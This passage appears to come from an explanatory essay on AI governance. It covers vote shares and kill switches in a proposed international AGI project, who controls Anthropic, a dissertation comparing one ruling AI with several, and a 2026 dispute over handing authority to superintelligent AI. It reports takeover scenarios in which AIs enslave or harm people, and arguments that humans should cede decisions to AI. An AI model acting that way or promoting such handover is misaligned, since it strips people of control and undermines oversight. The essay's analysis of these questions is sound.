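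The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its aims, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders' combined 67% would be just enough to pass them.

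Companies may buy shares but can't vote, so if they bought all of the 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone too. The proposal's summary includes a rule that would prevent this, which is that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

Other safeguards are physical. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders. If rebuilding the weights took any six of nine parts, for example, a thief would need six, and any four founders could block the rebuilding by withholding their parts. But kill switches would also give each founder a way to threaten the others. If each of nine founders had an independent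 2% chance per year of using its switch wrongly, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 17%. A variant in the proposal would let each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

The treaty would be temporary, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This reduces the danger of lock-in, because members could write better rules using what they had learned and help from advanced AI. But the United States might be far more powerful by then and have little reason to renegotiate. The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about it, partly because the intelligence explosion may be milder than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

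### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows how one leading AI company divides voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a holding company belonging to the seven co-founders has a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Any four founders who agree can therefore win almost any shareholder vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

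Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust could therefore restrain the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would run the company once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

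This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but it also protects the founders from investors who want more caution. For an ordinary company this might not matter much, since customers can leave and courts can punish it. But if Anthropic gained a lead that nobody could close, a handful of people would have great power over everyone else, and the most obvious outside check would be the US government. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so such a lead isn't far-fetched.

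### One AI or several?

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), compares one ruling AI with several that have different goals and can't destroy one another. In the worst case, the AIs enslave people and later let them die out. Wu thinks extinction is less likely with several AIs, because one may block another's plan to exterminate people if the plan would help a rival. In the best case, the AIs want to help, but one might misunderstand happiness and drug everyone to produce it. If it were the only AI, nobody could undo the damage. In the intermediate case, having several AIs lets people join the friendlier ones against the rest instead of waiting to see what one ruler does. Wu concludes that several AIs are better in all three cases.

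Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that several AIs are better overall, because the number of AIs may change how likely each case is. In the following example the numbers are invented:

| Case | Value with one AI | Value with several | Chance with one AI | Chance with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 95 | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Intermediate | 40 | 50 | 20% | 30% |
| Worst | 0 | 10 | 20% | 30% |
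| Average | 65 | 58 | | |

Several AIs do better than one in every row, but one does better on average because a developer without rivals was more likely to align it. Wu's argument also leaves out people who die while AIs fight each other. It is still a good argument about correcting mistakes. If something has already gone wrong, it helps to have another powerful system that hasn't made the same mistake.

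### Handing over decisions

People might also give power to AI voluntarily. In November 2026 this became a public dispute between AI leaders. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to give it authority may be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cites an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

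Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy for AI could save many lives. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,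 agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

All these executives sell AI and have reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do with a decisive lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Mills had quoted him as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make better ones.

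The line between performing tasks and governing is also hard to maintain. Suppose an AI drafts a health ministry's budget, and officials accept it every year because it has always been better than theirs. They still have the legal power to reject it, but after twenty years there may be nobody left in the ministry who knows how to write a budget or recognise a bad one. Officials can at least use a second system to check the first if several independent developers offer them, but they have to rely on the draft without that check if one company supplies the only capable system.
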